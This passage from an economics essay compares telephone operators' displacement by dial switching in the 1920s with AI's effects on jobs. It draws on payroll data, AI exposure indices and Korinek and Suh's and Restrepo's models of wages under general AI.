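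Among operators, the lasting losses fell on women who already had the job, especially those over 25, while in the AI studies the weakest employment is among people in their early twenties. Part of this apparent reversal comes from comparing different measures. The 19% gap is about jobs in exposed occupations, and the equivalent for the switch to dial is the 50% to 80% fall in the number of young operators in a converted city. By that measure, young workers lost heavily both times. The finding that young women coped well is about whether they had any job at all, and the equivalent for AI is the 1.9% fall in total young employment in the ADP sample.

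So far, AI has affected experienced workers differently than dial did. One explanation is that dial took over nearly all of a local operator's work in one night, whereas AI still does a small part of most jobs. Another is that AI may not replace the skills people gain from experience. A long-serving operator was good at connecting calls quickly, which the machine also did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI instead substitutes for knowledge learned from books and makes judgement acquired through practice more valuable. They found faster growth among experienced workers in occupations that depend on such judgement, although this is only a correlation.

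It is also possible that experienced workers' losses have yet to arrive. Operators in unconverted cities were doing well until the cutover too.

The least certain part of the comparison is whether young people shut out of exposed occupations have found other work. ADP's clients include relatively few restaurants, hotels and shops, and few very small firms. In the 1920s, restaurants hired many of the young women who would otherwise have become operators, so a sample like ADP's would have missed much of that adjustment. The payroll data would look much the same whether today's graduates are at home without work or working in cafés or for new businesses, so if they are working, the data will make their situation look worse than it is.

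Total employment is the most common source of reassurance about AI and jobs, but national totals of telephone operators also looked reassuring in the 1920s. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said ten years earlier that people should stop training as radiologists. AI has since become common in medical imaging, but it has not replaced radiologists, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. Radiologists are now in short supply, partly because the population is ageing. Their example and the payroll totals both support the view that AI changes jobs without eliminating them.

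### What the AI data cannot yet show

The tenth anniversary of ChatGPT's release will be in November 2032, but the Danish records cover only two years and the American payroll data three years and seven months. Feigenbaum and Gross could observe women after most had finished adjusting to a one-time change. The employment gap linked to AI was still growing in the latest month of data, so nobody can yet say where it will settle.

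Researchers also lack places that AI has not reached, because it arrived in every American city at about the same time. Lowell, with its manual switchboards, gave a reasonable picture of what Lawrence would have been like without dial. For AI, the nearest substitute is to compare states. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where workers use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. But states that use Claude heavily probably differ in other ways that affect young office workers, such as how many technology firms they have.

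The long-term effect of missing a first job is also unknown. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that early earnings strongly influence lifetime earnings, so a few bad years of hiring could matter for decades. The operator study did not measure this effect for young women. Researchers could measure it with payroll records, which follow individuals over time, but only after a firm has hired them.

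## Does the comparison hold if AI can do most kinds of work?

The young women who could not become operators found other work because dial equipment could not type letters, wait on tables or set hair. A technology that could also do those jobs would take away these alternatives as well as the operator jobs. Whether the comparison holds for general AI therefore depends on how much work AI leaves to people and how well that work pays.

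*What Will Everyone Do for a Living?* (Kuttner, 2026) describes an employee of Kuttner's phone company who spent about half an hour on a question about the cost of calls from London and still could not complete the request. The company's AI agent then did it in about five minutes. One phone call is weak evidence, but Kuttner argues more broadly that AI threatens factories and much of the service economy, where most of the would-be operators found work.

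Job losses from AI could be hard to offset even if AI could do only some kinds of work. A cutover removed about 1.5% of working young women's jobs, so other occupations had to grow by about 1.5% to compensate. If a technology removed 10% of jobs, the rest would have to grow by 11%, and if it removed half, the rest would have to double. In the first half of the twentieth century, white-collar work grew fast enough to offset a 1.5-point loss in two and a half years. At that pace, offsetting a 30-point loss would take 50 years.

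### How exposed are the jobs that replaced operating?

The next table lists the occupations that grew after cutovers, with the generative AI exposure of the nearest modern job to each. The scores come from a global index that runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the technology at the start of 2025.

| Occupation that grew after cutovers | Growth in share of working young women, percentage points | Nearest modern job | Exposure score |
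|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 | Waiters | Outside the 112 exposed occupations |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 | Typists | 0.65 |
| | | Secretaries | 0.58 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | Beauticians | Outside the 112 exposed occupations |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 | Shop sales assistants | 0.38 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 | Data entry clerks | 0.70 |

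Data entry clerks have the highest score of any occupation, followed by typists. The few people who still operate telephone switchboards score 0.54.

Office jobs accounted for about 36% of the growth in the table, while restaurants and beauty parlours accounted for 59%. The office share was only about a quarter among women aged 16 to 20, but just over half among those aged 21 to 25. If AI like today's had closed office jobs to them, most of the younger group could still have gone into restaurants, but the older group would have lost the alternative that paid almost as well as the switchboard.

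Records of how people use AI support the same conclusion. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that use of Claude covered 70.1% of the work of customer service representatives and 67.1% of data entry. For 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, it covered none of their work. A March 2026 article in Fortune adds dishwashers to that group and notes that these jobs require someone to be physically present.

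However, exposure scores depend heavily on how researchers define exposure. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models judge whether a current AI agent could at least halve the time needed for each of 18,796 tasks without lowering quality. They compared the results with the widely used GPT-4 scores from 2023. The score for court reporters, probably the closest modern job to a stenographer's, fell from 0.96 to 0.21 because the work happens in real time. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Office and administrative work as a whole scored well below its 2023 level, so the office route may be more open than the table suggests.

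Both indices rate only software. Mouchel and colleagues told their models to assume an AI system with no physical sensors or machinery, so waiting on tables scores low partly because software cannot carry plates. The score does not measure how exposed the job is to robots that could.

### What if machines take half of people's tasks?

In the task model from "Why did other jobs grow?", the average wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker. Suppose again that the share is 0.60 and output per worker is $100 a day, so the wage is $60. If AI takes half of people's tasks, labour's share falls to 0.30, and output per worker has to double to keep the wage at $60.

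The saving on each task AI takes over raises output. If AI costs 1/*c* as much as people on every one of those tasks, output grows by a factor of *c* to the power 0.30, so it might double if AI costs about a tenth as much as people.

| Cost of AI compared with people | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $100 | $30 |
| Half | $123 | $37 |
| A fifth | $162 | $49 |
| A tenth | $200 | $60 |
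| A hundredth | $398 | $119 |

In this model, very cheap AI raises wages even after it takes over half of people's work. The fewer tasks people keep, the cheaper AI has to be to prevent wages from falling. If people kept only 1% of all tasks, AI would have to cost about a thousandth as much as they do to hold the wage at $60. If they kept none, labour's share in the formula would be zero, however little AI cost.

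New tasks could restore labour's share, as new secretarial work may have done after cutovers. If new tasks made up 30% of the total and people did all of them, the share would return to 0.60. It would recover only to 0.45 if AI took half of the new tasks as they appeared, and would stay at 0.30 if AI took all of them. A doctor in the 1920s who wanted typed notes on patients had to hire a stenographer, but a doctor today can buy software to do it.

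Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to expect AI to take many new tasks immediately. They argue that a new job only recombines small mental steps that people could already perform. The new job of writing instructions for AI systems, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging it. An AI system that can do each step could do the new job as soon as someone invents it.

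### Two models of general AI and wages

Korinek and Suh model the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. This is a stronger assumption than general AI, which does most tasks. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by how much computation a machine needs for each, and assume that machines become able to do steadily more complex tasks. They also assume that more of one task cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

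"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines take over increasingly complex tasks. The results depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. The human brain has finite computing capacity, which suggests there is. In that case, under the model, machines eventually do everything, and wages fall to what a machine doing the same work would earn. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages can rise forever if enough of them remain.

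Wages can collapse before machines can do every task. People are scarce only while the share of tasks that only they can do is larger than their share of the economy's total capacity to work, including machines. The simulations start with 4.6 units of machinery and other capital for each unit of labour, so people supply 1 unit in 5.6, or about 18%. At that point, machines can do 61% of tasks. If the amount of capital stayed the same, people would stop being scarce once machines could do 82%. Some people would then have to do the same tasks as machines, and competition would bring everyone's wage down to the machine's level.

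| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise at close to 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

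By Korinek and Suh's formulas, the wage falls from about 1.4 units to 0.5, a drop of almost two-thirds. Wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, because new machinery makes the remaining human work more valuable. With their numbers, if the ranking of tasks has no end, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse.

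The bout of automation scenario looks most like the operators' history, since labour recovers once the economy has adjusted. But the recovery takes about nine years in the simulation, and it depends on the long tail of tasks that machines cannot yet do. Limited natural resources worsen the outlook. When Korinek and Suh gave resources such as minerals a 10% share in production, wages peaked after about ten years even under business as usual. But if AI also speeds up research, wages can keep rising after labour is no longer scarce.

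*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) identifies the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between the scenarios. Nobody has measured how complex the hardest human tasks are, so we cannot use the model to judge which scenario is likely.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo, a co-author of the task model, divides work into two kinds:

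- **Bottleneck work** is work that the economy cannot keep growing without, such as producing energy, delivering goods or advancing science.
- **Supplementary work** is work that can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows. Possible examples are hospitality, crafts and live performance.

In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human. People still earn wages in both kinds of work because they save computing power that is useful elsewhere, but the value of that computing power limits their pay. If $8 of computing could do an hour of a typist's work, no employer would pay a typist more than $8 an hour for long. Total income keeps growing with computing power while wages stop rising, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

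Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. People could always form a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much in total. Some groups can still lose, and the proof assumes that computing power and labour are the only scarce resources. If the zone needs land that people outside it also want, for example, only the combined total of wages and income from land is guaranteed not to fall.

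Restrepo's result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, although the two seem to conflict. Restrepo's starting point is an economy in which people produce everything without computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers without machines would earn 0.5, exactly the wage after the collapse. Much of today's pay comes from working with machines that cannot replace people, and a guarantee of what people could earn without machines does not protect that part.

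An April article in Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work will not be automated because it is not important enough. The paper more cautiously raises the possibility that much of today's work may never be automated, and it does not estimate how much.

### Could people keep enough of the work?

People could still have work even if AI were better at everything, as long as computing power is scarce. Suppose an hour of computing can produce $200 of drug research or $30 of typing. Using it for typing gives up $170, so it makes sense to leave the typing to people even if AI types better. Economists call this comparative advantage. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses it using the example of people trading with ants, which are worse than people at everything but could still do small jobs that people have no time for.

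Computing power looks scarce when measured against human brains. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second at their peak, and that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The computers would therefore match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and AI does not need to imitate a whole brain to answer a customer's phone call.

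The argument weakens as computing power grows. Once drug research has enough, additional computing goes to other uses, and eventually to typing. Restrepo shows that computing must eventually take on all bottleneck work, because an economy cannot keep growing if it expands only some of the things it needs. Even while computing is scarce, comparative advantage guarantees people useful work but not good pay. In the example, nobody would pay more than $30 for the typing, and the price would fall as computing became cheaper.

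Tasks that AI cannot do may protect the jobs that contain them. In *Messy Jobs* (2026), quoted in Chicago Booth Review, the economists Garicano, Li and Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that someone must do together. Besides reading scans, for example, radiologists check them against a patient's history, judge their urgency, explain the results and sign the report, so they are still in demand although American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products.

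Operators also had tasks that the machines could not do, yet an exchange needed only about a third as many operators after a cutover. If AI does nine-tenths of a job, employment stays level only if demand for the work grows tenfold. In Restrepo's model, workers who do the last task that AI cannot do may earn high wages because they are scarce, but they lose that premium suddenly when AI can do it. A shortage of radiologists today therefore helps current radiologists but is weak evidence about what future ones will earn.

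Some customers may prefer to be served by a person. This matters for the operators' history because restaurants and beauty parlours provided more than half of the growth in other work. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to leave to people, such as priest and judge, "nostalgic jobs". In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even if machines could do everything.

They also give reasons why the preference for people might not last. If AI judges became clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving decisions to people, and customers might one day be unable to tell a robot from a person. Restrepo similarly asks whether therapy patients would insist on a human if they could have a tireless system that matched the best therapists in the world. People eat in some restaurants without table service but pay for it in others, so the preference probably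 varies a great deal by occasion.

Even a lasting preference for human service would not guarantee good pay. If office workers lost their jobs to AI and applied to restaurants, many more people would compete for each job. Restaurants also need customers with money to spend, and in Restrepo's model most income goes to the owners of computing power. Demand for human service would then depend on how much those owners spend on it, or on whether governments share the income, for instance through a universal payment. The cities hit hardest by the Depression showed how much recovery after telephone cutovers depended on spending.

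AI could also create jobs by making goods cheaper, since people would buy more of them or spend the savings on other things, and somebody has to produce what they buy. Dial service offered little evidence for this because telephone customers usually paid more after a cutover. Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulate a 1% fall in the price of imported AI in a model of a Latin American economy, and find that the effect on jobs depends on how easily employers can replace workers with AI. Formal employment and wages rise if AI and workers mainly complement each other, but if AI mainly replaces workers, employers want fewer formal staff and more people rely on informal work without legal protections.

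In that model, informal work absorbs people whom better-paying employers no longer need, as restaurants did in the 1920s, so total employment can hold up while jobs get worse. Under general AI, the extra spending might do little for workers, because AI could also produce whatever people bought with their savings.

### Were operators a hard test or an easy one?

Feigenbaum and Gross think their findings apply beyond telephones, partly because the operators faced an unusually severe shock. Dial service only replaced workers, while AI and other software can either replace workers or make them more productive, and it is often unclear which effect will dominate. Feigenbaum and Gross also doubt that many single technologies today would affect a group as large as the operators. If towns could adjust to losing so many jobs suddenly, they should adjust more easily to losing them gradually.

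This argument holds for speed but not for breadth, because dial replaced people more abruptly than AI but left more other work alone. In 1920 operators were only about 2% of working women, a limit that Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge. Mouchel and colleagues put 23% to 30% of all US workers in occupations with an AI exposure score above 0.5. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since exposed workers will not necessarily lose their jobs, but AI exposure covers a far wider range of work.

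The operators were also a favoured group, and Feigenbaum and Gross note that they may have had more alternatives than other women. But the barriers that all women faced could have made the adjustment harder, and which influence was stronger cannot be determined from the data. A displaced worker today may have neither the operators' advantages nor their option of living on a husband's wage.

### Do workers have more time to adjust to AI?

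In 2024 Feigenbaum and Gross wrote that most of today's automation threats would unfold over longer periods, giving future workers time to choose different courses and careers. This has held up so far for experienced workers, since studies have not found that AI has measurably reduced their jobs or pay.

The comparison fits young people less well. A student who began a four-year degree in September 2022 chose it before ChatGPT existed, and by June 2026, around the time that student graduated, ADP payroll data already showed far fewer young people working in the most exposed occupations. Before a cutover, a school leaver knew which job was disappearing and roughly when, whereas a student choosing a course today has to guess which work AI will do in four years.

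How much time remains for everyone else depends on what AI still cannot do. Mouchel and colleagues say current systems can carry out multi-step work in web browsers and office software under human direction. They counted the US workers in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5, and varied the weight they gave to tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software, links to a company's systems or the ability to interpret images. The ranges below cover two versions of their index, one adjusted to match actual use of Claude.

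| Weight given to tasks that need more than a standard AI agent | Workers in exposed occupations | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 to 13.9 million | 7% to 11% |
| Half | 30.1 to 39.0 million | 23% to 30% |
| Full | 45.0 to 48.7 million | 34% to 37% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is mostly work that AI could speed up once firms had connected it to their own systems. AT&T was in a similar position when it had a working switch but still had to change its numbering, billing and staffing. This similarity is the best support for a longer horizon. The support would be weaker if AI agents could do much of the connecting themselves, because the obstacle would then shrink as the technology improved.

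Physical work is the clearest limit on AI in late 2026. Mouchel and colleagues' index gave 84% to 90% of physical tasks an exposure score of 0.10 or less, depending on the version. The average score was about 0.09 to 0.13 in the lowest-paid fifth of the workforce, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 in the highest-paid fifth. AI therefore threatens the better-paid alternatives first and leaves open many of the lower-paid jobs that young women took after cutovers.

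How long those jobs stay open depends on robots. Korinek and Suh expect advances in robotics to affect manual work much as AI affects office work, and Restrepo's model assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a job needs. These exposure indices rate only what software can do without a body, so they would not predict job losses among waiters if robots became cheap and reliable enough to wait on tables.
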